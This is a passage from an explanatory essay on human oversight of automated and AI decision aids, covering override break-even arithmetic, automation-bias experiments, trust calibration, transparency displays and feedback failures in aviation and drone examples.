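$$e\,d\,H_{\text{miss}} > (1-e)\,f\,H_{\text{add}}$$

For the system with 2 per cent errors, this holds if a missed error is more than about 4.1 times as harmful as an added one. Suppose the system chooses landing sites for delivery drones. Its errors land drones among pedestrians, while the operator's errors send drones back to the depot with their parcels. Over 1,000 flights, the operator reduces the number of dangerous landings from 20 to 8 but adds 49 late deliveries. Her average accuracy is worse than the system's, but the company should keep her because a dangerous landing is so much more harmful than a late parcel.

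The weights can also raise the break-even error rate above 7.7 per cent if the operator's needless overrides are the dangerous ones, such as taking manual control of a landing that the autopilot was flying correctly in fog.

A single value of $d$ can also mislead. An operator who corrects 60 per cent of all errors might be catching the obvious, trivial ones and missing the serious ones. Anyone justifying an override by the harm it prevents should estimate $d$ separately for the most harmful errors.

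### Why shared blind spots make detection worse

$d$ is the operator's success rate on the cases that the system gets wrong, and these may be unusually hard for her too. An operator who is right 90 per cent of the time overall may therefore catch fewer than 90 per cent of the system's errors.

Suppose glare obscures one landing site in ten. The operator, working alone, judges 96 per cent of the clear sites correctly but only 36 per cent of the obscured ones, for an average of 90 per cent. If the software makes mistakes only at obscured sites, she can correct at most 36 per cent of them. Watching the software's camera feed more carefully would hardly help. A second camera at another angle might help, because glare would be less likely to obscure both views.

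Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people to decide whether two photographs of strangers showed the same person, a task like checking passports. Pairs that a facial recognition algorithm came closer to getting wrong also tended to be harder for people. The correlation was 0.56 for photographs of the same person and 0.27 for photographs of different people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

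Carragher and Hancock then tested whether people would do better without this overlap. In one condition, they made the system err only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. They expected people to catch these obvious mistakes, accept the rest of the advice and beat the system. The system was right 90.5 per cent of the time, but people using it were right only 82.9 per cent. Another group, whose system erred on the hardest pairs, did about as well, at 83.1 per cent.

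Shared blind spots are only part of the explanation. People often accepted advice they could have seen was wrong, and they also overruled a lot of correct advice.

### Face-matching teams that did worse than the algorithm

A later experiment allows a direct estimate of $d$ and $f$. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with advice from a system they knew was right 95 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent with the advice, but remained below the system's.

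The system made two errors in each person's 40 pairs, and people corrected about 56 per cent of them. Average accuracy was 91.3 per cent, so people must also have overturned about 7 per cent of the system's correct decisions. At these rates, overrides would break even if the system's error rate were about 11 per cent, more than twice its actual rate.

Even if people had corrected every system error, their needless overrides would have left them with an error rate of about 6.5 per cent, compared with the system's 5 per cent. At the detection rate they achieved, they would have made fewer errors than the system only if they had wrongly overridden fewer than 3 per cent of its correct decisions.

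Wrong advice also made people worse at judging the pairs on which the system erred, since they got about 78 per cent of those pairs right without advice. People who said beforehand that they trusted the system corrected fewer of its errors than people who did not (53 per cent against 67), yet their overall accuracy improved more. This makes sense when a system is nearly always right, because believing it too often lowers accuracy less than doubting it too often.

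Most participants apparently expected this problem. Although they knew the system was right 95 per cent of the time, they predicted they would be right 81.5 per cent of the time with its help, and only 12 of the 160 thought they would improve on it. In fact, 37 did, and 15 of those made no mistakes. The system made only two errors, so luck probably explains some of these results, but the best performers also tended to be better than average without help. Selecting operators for skill might therefore raise $d$ and lower $f$.

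The participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a small payment, so border officers might do better. But Carragher and Hancock note that many professionals are no better than average at matching unfamiliar faces. They also cite research in which people and an algorithm judged faces separately, and the average of their answers was more accurate than either alone. This method keeps the algorithm's answer from influencing the person, but the person would need a separate way to report an absurd mistake.

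### Automation bias among radiologists

Automation bias can lower $d$ even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

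Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5 per cent of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8 per cent.

Putting these averages into the formula shows which groups would have beaten the aid they were checking. The face-matching results are included for comparison.

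| Group | Error rate of the aid | $d$ | $f$ | Break-even error rate | Error rate of people using the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, matching faces (Carragher and colleagues) | 5% | 0.56 | 0.07 | 11% | 8.7% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 51% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 43% | 36% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 28% | 29% |

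Only the very experienced radiologists would have done better than the aid, and only slightly. Inexperienced readers were about as likely to end up with the right answer after bad advice as with the wrong answer after good advice, so their reviews were almost no help in telling whether the aid was correct.

The radiologists' figures show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. They come from a simulated product with a very high error rate, so they aren't an estimate of how often doctors are misled in hospitals.

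### Does judging first help?

A popular remedy for automation bias is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. Usually, the operator has to record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Earlier work, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, found that such techniques could reduce overreliance on AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a malfunctioning system.

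Their 48 participants were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was a working AI. They were told it was 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers had set its answers to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

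Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Their first answers also showed how well people could do without the AI.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. In the first block, participants would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every answer the AI gave. Even if they never caught its one error, they must have changed at least 9 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones to score 81.5 per cent. From the second block on, their overrides improved on the failing AI's accuracy, but its advice left them less accurate than people's unassisted first answers.

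Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Those who judged first therefore agreed with a wrong answer almost half the time, often after entering the right one.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, participants became less confident in their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers did not become less accurate. A plausible reason is that the AI repeatedly disagreed with them. Someone who believes the AI is 96 per cent accurate will reasonably take each disagreement as evidence of her own mistake. Cognitive forcing helps her form an independent opinion, but it doesn't help her decide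 whether to keep it when the AI disagrees.

Only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and when asked directly about changes, only 37.5 per cent said they had noticed it. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI's accuracy had dropped from 90 per cent to zero.

This is good evidence against relying on cognitive forcing alone, but it is one trial of isolated recordings. In clinical work, doctors can examine the patient, and AI systems seldom fail this completely within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures also make the last block hard to interpret, because participants may have reacted to them as well as to the wrong advice. Asking for a first judgement may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as maintaining doctors' skills.

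People may not correct an AI's wrong advice even when they see its consequences. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. In fact, both groups of patients responded equally well. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to reveal the mistake, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

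A hospital may be more able than an individual doctor to notice that an AI is failing, because it can compare thousands of outputs. If the share of heart sounds that the AI classifies as abnormal doubles in a week, monitoring software can detect the change even if no single case looks odd. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for finding malfunctions in this way.

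### What the meta-analyses found

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. A person and an AI working together usually did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This roughly matches the break-even formula, since a weaker AI makes more errors for the person to correct. The average loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

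An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots, and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely performance varies. A difference of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium.

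| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The evidence does not establish that the loss has grown. The new estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, and it shrinks to −0.20 if outlying experiments are left out. The second comparison also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. A company that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff also lacks this test, so it could report a large benefit even if its assisted staff were less accurate than the AI alone.

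Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that dividing the work may be more productive than having a person check everything. But this finding comes from exploratory comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The automated search may also have introduced mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

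The benchmark is also demanding because the analysis compares each team with the better of the person or the AI, even when a designer could not have known in advance which one to choose.

### Why detection falls as systems improve

The break-even formula already makes supervision harder to justify as $e$ falls. In practice, $d$ may fall as well.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators can struggle to take over from automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's main jobs become watching for failures, which people do badly over long periods, and taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over demands more skill than routine work, but automation removes the routine work that would have maintained the operator's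 skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

An operator who has been watching instead of acting may be slower to notice a failure, may not know how the situation developed, and may be out of practice at the task she has to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Its causes need different remedies. A clearer display can help her understand the situation, but only practice can restore her ability to land a drone by hand.

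Skill loss is the slowest of these effects, so short experiments can hardly measure it. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study from several medical centres that linked working with AI to a risk of skill loss in doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.

### Returning to manual control

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation lowered operators' workload and improved routine performance, but reduced their awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed and they had to take over. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

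*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes an air traffic control simulation in which 204 students watched for pairs of aircraft that would come too close together. For half of the students, the automation resolved these conflicts by itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to work out which pairs would conflict. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

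Students with the highlighting version resolved the missed conflicts faster. They had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout, so they were probably still tracking the traffic when the automation missed a conflict. However, the automation failed about once every 15 minutes, and a real controller might go months without a failure. The experiment may therefore understate the problem for very reliable systems.

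Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students about their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation every three minutes. Students resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, the opposite of what we would expect if trust simply made people careless. In an earlier study by the same group, responses slowed as trust rose. One result concerns accuracy and the other speed, but together they make trust a poor signal for deciding when an operator needs help.

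Griffiths and colleagues cite several studies that did not find the lumberjack effect. Even where it occurs, a lower detection rate doesn't necessarily make the whole system less safe. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, but its operator now catches 20 per cent of errors instead of 60. Leaving needless overrides aside, uncaught errors fall from 1.6 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If the upgrade had cut the error rate only to 2.5 per cent, uncaught errors would have risen to 2 per cent. A company has to measure both rates to know whether the machine's improvement outweighs the operator's decline.

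### Measuring how people cope when the AI gets worse

Most evaluations of people working with AI measure average performance while the AI is working normally. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test that deliberately makes the AI worse and measures how much of a person's performance remains. Liu tried the measures on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

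One measure compares people's performance before and after an AI's advice turns bad. In a chess study, the AI's suggestions were mostly good for 20 rounds, then mostly bad. People chose good moves 69.6 per cent of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8 per cent in the five rounds after it and 32.8 per cent in the next five. The score is the average of the two later rates divided by the first, or about 0.39. The bad advice caused the drop, because the moves people considered before seeing the AI's suggestion did not get noticeably worse.

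The partial recovery shows that people can adapt to a failing AI when it fails often and obviously. Carragher and Hancock similarly found that a face-matching system that was right only 55 per cent of the time did not make people less accurate, even when nobody had told them how unreliable it was.

The other version of the test uses only cases where the AI is wrong, and compares people's answers before and after they see its advice. Their answers afterwards correspond to $d$, and their earlier answers show what $d$ would have been without the advice, so the comparison separates a shared blind spot from automation bias.

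| Task | Right before wrong advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 47.3% | 45.7% |

In trip planning, wrong advice had almost no effect on performance. People were already getting those cases wrong, so training them to resist the AI would have achieved little. In the art task, resisting bad advice would have helped a lot, but the people who resisted it best also tended to do worse when the advice was good. People could therefore do well on a stress test that measured only wrong advice by ignoring the AI altogether, so Liu recommends also reporting performance with good advice.

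Liu also found that a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance but did not help them avoid the AI's errors. Programmes designed only to calibrate people's confidence or trust could have the same weakness.

The proposal is a preprint by a single author, who developed the measures while looking at the data he tested them on. The chess score is also flawed because its baseline is performance with a good AI. Some of the drop comes from losing useful help, and would occur even in someone who ignored every bad suggestion. Comparing people's performance with the failing AI to their unaided performance would show whether the AI had made them worse.

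## How feedback shapes the operator's trust

When an operator disagrees with a machine, her trust in it affects which of them she decides is more likely to be wrong. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See described trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator bases her trust on her view of how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do, and feedback can change her view of all three.

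### Calibrated trust in clear weather and fog

Suppose the software that picks landing sites for delivery drones is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog. Its operator, judging the sites from video, would be right 85 per cent of the time in clear weather and 75 per cent in fog. Out of 100 landings, 80 are in clear weather and 20 in fog.

| Operator's trust | What she does | Good sites in clear weather (of 80) | Good sites in fog (of 20) | Total |
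|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Accepts every site | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Undertrust | Always uses her own judgement | 68 | 15 | 83 |
| Calibrated | Accepts sites in clear weather and uses her own judgement in fog | 76 | 15 | 91 |

More trust would help the second operator, but the third operator would lose three good landings. Designers who aim only to increase trust can therefore make a system less safe.

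An operator can also overrely on the software when her trust is right on average. The software picks a good site in 88 of the 100 landings. If she believes it is 88 per cent reliable in all weather, she will rate it above her own judgement and accept every site. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, because it doesn't change enough when the software's ability changes. She needs feedback on when the software is weak more than on how good it is overall.

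Even calibrated trust helps the operator only if she has a better alternative to the software's choice. If she were right only half the time in fog, she would do better to accept that choice than to make her own, and might do best not to land at all.

### Why trust ratings and reliance can differ

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of a session, but a single rating can't show whether trust changed with the weather. For example, an operator who learned to reject the software's choices in fog might give it the same overall score as before.

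Logs of her decisions are more informative if they separate the machine's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. A simple measure is the gap between two acceptance rates:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{recommendation right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{recommendation wrong})$$

An operator who accepts every recommendation has a gap of zero, as does one who rejects them all. An operator who accepts all the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones has a gap of 1. The gap measures reliance rather than trust, because an operator may accept a recommendation to land early out of caution, whether or not she trusts the software.

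### Successes, failures and outcome feedback

Successes raise trust and failures lower it, but experience improves calibration only if it covers the conditions the operator will face. If landing software makes errors on 5 per cent of landings in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog, an operator has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors in her first 20 clear-weather landings ($0.95^{20}$). She might reasonably conclude that the software is almost perfect, and she would have learned nothing about how it performs in fog. Five landings in fog would give her a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, so training could correct her impression quickly.

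The timing of an error can also affect trust. An operator who judges the software by its record so far will react much more strongly to an early failure than to a late one. A failure on the second landing leaves the record at 50 per cent, while a first failure on the hundredth leaves it at 99 per cent. After a long good record, such an operator can also miss a decline in accuracy. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, trust barely fell as the AI became less and less accurate.

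A false alarm may lead an operator to ignore warnings, while a missed hazard may lead her to check even when there is no warning.

Outcome feedback, which reports how each decision turned out, can raise or lower the operator's trust. It is often incomplete, because if she refuses a landing pad, the drone never lands there and she doesn't find out whether it was safe. An operator who distrusts the software and refuses every pad will therefore see no evidence that could change her mind. Designers could fill this gap by checking some of the refused pads later with another drone's camera.

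Outcomes can also be hard to interpret, as they were for the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment. To detect that an AI has misclassified patients, people have to compare results across groups of patients instead of judging each patient separately.

### Stated reliability and confidence displays

Operators who are told how reliable a machine is tend to adjust their trust toward the stated figure. This improves the calibration of their trust only if the figure is true for the current conditions. A label giving the landing software's overall accuracy as 88 per cent would be true, but it would encourage the operator to accept the software's choices in fog, where it is less accurate. Separate figures for clear weather and fog would help the operator make a better decision.

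Giving operators an accurate figure for a system's accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will rely on it appropriately. In Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people knew how accurate the system was but still overruled it too often.

A confidence display gives a figure for each decision, so it can raise the operator's trust in one landing site and lower it in the next. This improves calibration only if the figures match how often the software is right, so that decisions shown at 60 per cent are correct about 60 per cent of the time. Designers can check this by grouping past decisions by confidence and counting the errors in each group. The display will do harm if it still shows 95 per cent when fog has made the software less accurate, because it will lead the operator to trust the decisions she most needs to check.

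### A model of trust and workload

Some engineers have tried to adjust feedback to the operator's trust as it changes. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with an online game in which players searched buildings for gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but a player who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to an injury. Half the buildings contained gunmen. Players didn't know that the robot was right 70 per cent of the time.

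The robot's reports had three levels of transparency, or amount of information shown. At the low level, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the high level also included seven thermal images from inside the building. Each player searched 15 buildings at each level, and the researchers used data from 196 players to build a model.

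The model treats a player's trust and workload as each either low or high at any moment. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the system estimates them from compliance (whether the player agrees with the recommendation) and response time. In the fitted model, the chance of agreement is 97.87 per cent when trust is high and 0.29 per cent when it is low. Response time averages about 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3 seconds when it is high.

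The states can change from one building to the next. The chance of each change depends on the robot's current recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and the level of transparency. After each response, the system updates its estimate:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here, $b(s)$ is the probability that the player was in state $s$ before, $a$ stands for the three conditions that affect the change, and $o$ is the player's response. The sum predicts the new state $s'$, and the term before it adjusts the prediction according to how likely the response would be in $s'$.

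Suppose the system predicts an 87 per cent chance of high trust, which is also the model's estimate for a new player, and the player rejects the recommendation. The chance of high trust becomes

$$\frac{0.0213 \times 0.87}{0.0213 \times 0.87 + 0.9971 \times 0.13} \approx 0.13$$

A single refusal cuts the model's estimate of trust from 87 to 13 per cent, so the estimate reflects little more than the player's latest answer. If a player refuses because she sees gunmen in a thermal image, the system will probably classify her as distrustful, even though she has only noticed one error.

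### How the system chooses what to show

The system chooses the level of transparency that it expects to give the highest total reward, counting later buildings a little less than the current one. The reward combines two goals:

$$R = \zeta R_{\text{decision}} + (1-\zeta) R_{\text{time}}$$

Both parts are penalties in seconds. $R_{\text{decision}}$ covers the time spent searching and recovering from injuries, and $R_{\text{time}}$ covers the time spent deciding. They count equally when $\zeta$ is 0.5. At 0.91, a second lost through the choice of armour counts about ten times as much as a second spent deciding, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

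With these penalties, the system shouldn't always try to raise trust. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. The average penalty for following that advice is (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 23) = 9 seconds, whereas the penalty for heavy armour is always 7. A player who knows only the recommendation should therefore refuse light armour every time, even though the advice is right 70 per cent of the time. When the robot recommends heavy armour, she should agree, since the average penalty for light armour would be 17 seconds. Thermal images can help her find the buildings where light armour is safe.

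In most situations, high transparency was the level most likely to move players from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues think this happened because the extra information helped players notice faulty recommendations. The system therefore used high transparency to prevent overtrust. When $\zeta$ was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the thermal images when it estimated that trust was very likely to be high. When $\zeta$ was 0.5, it never showed the images, because players took too long to study them.

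Two further experiments, with usable data from 197 people, compared the adaptive system with fixed levels of transparency. Players made the best decisions when they always saw the thermal images, but they responded most slowly. With low transparency, they responded faster but made worse decisions. All three adaptive versions fell between these two on both measures. Players using the version with $\zeta$ at 0.91 made better decisions than those with a fixed medium level, but took longer.

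The weight $\zeta$ therefore lets designers trade accuracy for speed, but the adaptive system did not beat the fixed levels on both. The experiments also don't establish that estimating trust helped, because showing the thermal images for a random half of the buildings might have given a similar compromise. The model has other weaknesses. It assumes that trust and workload don't affect each other, and Akash and colleagues fitted it to missions in which the level of transparency never changed.

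### Access to an agent's reasoning in a convoy

Explanations don't reliably make people and AI more accurate together. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed how well people working with AI performed relative to the better of the two alone. But that result averages over many kinds of tasks and explanations, and individual experiments give some idea of when an explanation helps.

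*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people supervised a simulated military convoy with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes. Each participant received 18 recommendations over three missions, and six were wrong. Meanwhile, participants had to look for threats in camera feeds and answer their commander's questions. Messages and map icons gave every participant enough information to identify the wrong recommendations.

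Two experiments each had 60 people in three groups of 20. One group saw only the agent's recommendations. The second also saw the agent's reason, such as a possible bomb on the road, and the third saw both of these and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second experiment, it also showed hazards on the proposed route, and the agent's reasons covered both routes and how it had weighed each hazard.

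The table converts the average numbers of errors into acceptance rates. The gap is the measure described earlier, in percentage points.

| Experiment and group | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no reason | 93% | 54% | 39 | 58.6 |
| First: reason | 91% | 19% | 72 | 54.4 |
| First: reason and age | 94% | 44% | 50 | 61.6 |
| Second: no reason | 69% | 17% | 52 | 51.0 |
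| Second: reason | 68% | 15% | 53 | 51.8 |
| Second: reason and age | 74% | 25% | 49 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted far fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the agent's reasons, without a significant increase in decision time or workload. Also showing the age of the information undid much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that this was because the age was ambiguous. A participant who read that a report was four hours old still had to decide whether it was out of date, and may have deferred to the agent when unsure.

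The group that was best at telling right recommendations from wrong ones also gave the agent the lowest trust score. Its score was significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age, but not that of the group that saw no reason. Choosing the display with the highest trust score would more than double the acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with the best display.

In the second experiment, the agent's reasons had no significant effect on how often participants accepted wrong recommendations, probably because they already had enough information to compare the two routes themselves. Even those who saw no reasons accepted only 17 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

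But participants in the second experiment also rejected far more of the correct recommendations. When recommendations came without reasons, they rejected 31 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment. Their average score was 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment. Showing hazards on both routes seems to have replaced overreliance with needless overrides. The two experiments used different participants, so this comparison is less reliable than comparisons within each experiment.

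### Giving people the context behind a recommendation

An operator can also judge a recommendation by looking at the situation instead of the machine's reasoning. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Some participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Others saw the same information and answered a question about each part, while a control group saw none of it.

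Each participant then studied six charts of the proposed landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The recommendation was always right for 90 participants, while for another 90 it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under particular weather conditions.

When the AI was wrong, people with the context agreed with it significantly less often. Their agreement fell towards 40 per cent, so they still accepted many wrong recommendations. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

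Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context calibrated trust, but the context made no significant difference to trust in the AI's abilities on the questionnaire. Their evidence is stronger for calibrated reliance. They also emphasize giving the context before the recommendation, but the experiment compared people who had the context with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

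The context showed participants the weather conditions that caused the AI's errors, which may explain why it helped here when the age of a report did not help in the convoy. Judging first did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it gave them no extra evidence of this kind. An operator who sees fog on the drone's camera has reason to doubt its landing software only if she knows that fog makes it less reliable.

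### Explanations for expert and student air traffic controllers

Explanations may affect experts and beginners differently. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 experts with an average of 15 years' experience and 10 students near the end of their training. In a realistic simulator, an algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that were going to pass too close together.

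A plain display showed the proposed routes and the instructions the controller should give. The other display, a heatmap, also showed alternatives the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and unsafe ones in red. A controller could use it to see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

The researchers estimated workload from the ratio of theta brain waves at the front of the head, which tend to increase with mental effort, to alpha waves further back, which tend to decrease. With the heatmap, workload was significantly lower and controllers were more willing to use the tool. Neither effect differed significantly between experts and students, although students were more willing to use the tool with either display.

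In interviews, however, the experts favoured the plain display. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Expertise may therefore affect people's display preference more than their mental workload, but a comparison of 11 people with 10 could easily miss a moderate difference in workload.

Extra information increased workload in the Mars experiment but reduced it in the heatmap experiment, plausibly because the tasks differed. The Mars participants had to study additional screens, and some had to answer questions about them. The heatmap showed controllers which turns were safe, so they didn't have to work that out themselves. The studies also measured workload differently, since the Mars participants rated their own.

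Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately controllers resolved the conflicts, so their results can't show whether the heatmap improved calibration. Controllers might be more willing to use a tool because they understand its limits or because a detailed picture makes its proposals look convincing.

### Adjusting the recommendation

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, so being able to override a system may also affect trust in it. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues studied a NASA tool that recommends airports for flights that have to divert. Its users were four airline dispatchers and two pilots, each monitoring up to 30 simulated aircraft from the ground.

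An improved version showed how the tool had weighted factors such as fuel, weather and medical care, and let users change the weights. In one example with a seriously ill passenger, the tool recommended Cheyenne because its airport was close to a trauma centre. Denver's airport was nearer to the aircraft but farther from trauma care. A user who thought an early landing was more important could give more weight to arrival time and search again.

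With the improved version, users were significantly more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, rating their confidence 7.83 out of 9 instead of 6.33. Their willingness to rely on the tool's recommendations without hesitation did not change significantly (5.67 against 5.17), but six people are too few to rule out a real effect. The improved version also included electronic checklists, so the adjustable weights may not have caused the increase in confidence.

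Adjusting the weights could help users calibrate their trust by showing how much a recommendation depends on them. If a small change moves Denver to the top of the list, the user learns that the choice was close. If Cheyenne stays at the top under every reasonable weighting, she has more reason to accept it, provided the data are correct. But the ratings that Brandt and colleagues report can't show whether users chose better airports. A user who adjusts the weights until the tool recommends the airport she already preferred may also gain confidence without any new evidence that she is right.

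## How alarms, status displays and takeover requests fail

An operator can't judge how far to trust a machine, or override it at the right moment, without good information about what it is doing. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that many accidents people blame on too much automation come from inadequate feedback. He thought the automation of the time was powerful enough to take over people's work but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep its operators informed. A Royal Society journal published the paper in 1990.

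Feedback can fail in at least six ways, which the table illustrates with the delivery drone.

| Failure | Example with the drone | What designers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The autopilot leans harder and harder into a crosswind, and nothing on the screen changes | How long a fault lasts before the operator notices it |
| Late | A takeover request arrives two seconds before the drone reaches a crane | The time available, compared with the time slow operators need |
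| Ambiguous | "Hold" could mean hovering here or keeping the present course | How often operators can name the current mode and the next action |
| Too frequent | One broken sensor sets off 40 alarms | Alarms per operator in the busiest ten minutes |
| Wrong | An alarm reports an obstacle on a clear roof | The share of alarms that are genuine and the share of events missed |
| Impossible to act on | A low-battery warning appears when no landing site is within range | The share of warnings that leave at least one workable response |

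### Absent feedback and the silent autopilot

Norman's clearest example comes from a report an airline captain filed with NASA in 1987. His three-engined aircraft had levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed fuel falling in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding any engine. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was streaming from one wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) out of balance. The autopilot had corrected for the imbalance so smoothly that the only sign was the wheel slowly turning. An autopilot's smooth corrections had also hidden the failing engine on the China Airlines 747.

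Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have started looking for the cause.

Silence can be dangerous even without automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft approached Cape Cod, Massachusetts, too low. The first officer pointed this out, but the captain didn't reply. He hardly ever did, so the first officer didn't realise that he was incapacitated, possibly dead. The aircraft crashed. In an earlier United Airlines simulator test, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Silence is a useful warning only if the operator usually gets a reply, which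 is a good reason for a drone to regularly confirm that it is working normally.

In all these cases, the crew could in principle have found the information they needed. Norman later took part in an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, where the second officer missed the turned wheel despite having read the incident report. Designers therefore have to measure how soon operators notice a fault, since putting the evidence somewhere in the cockpit isn't enough.

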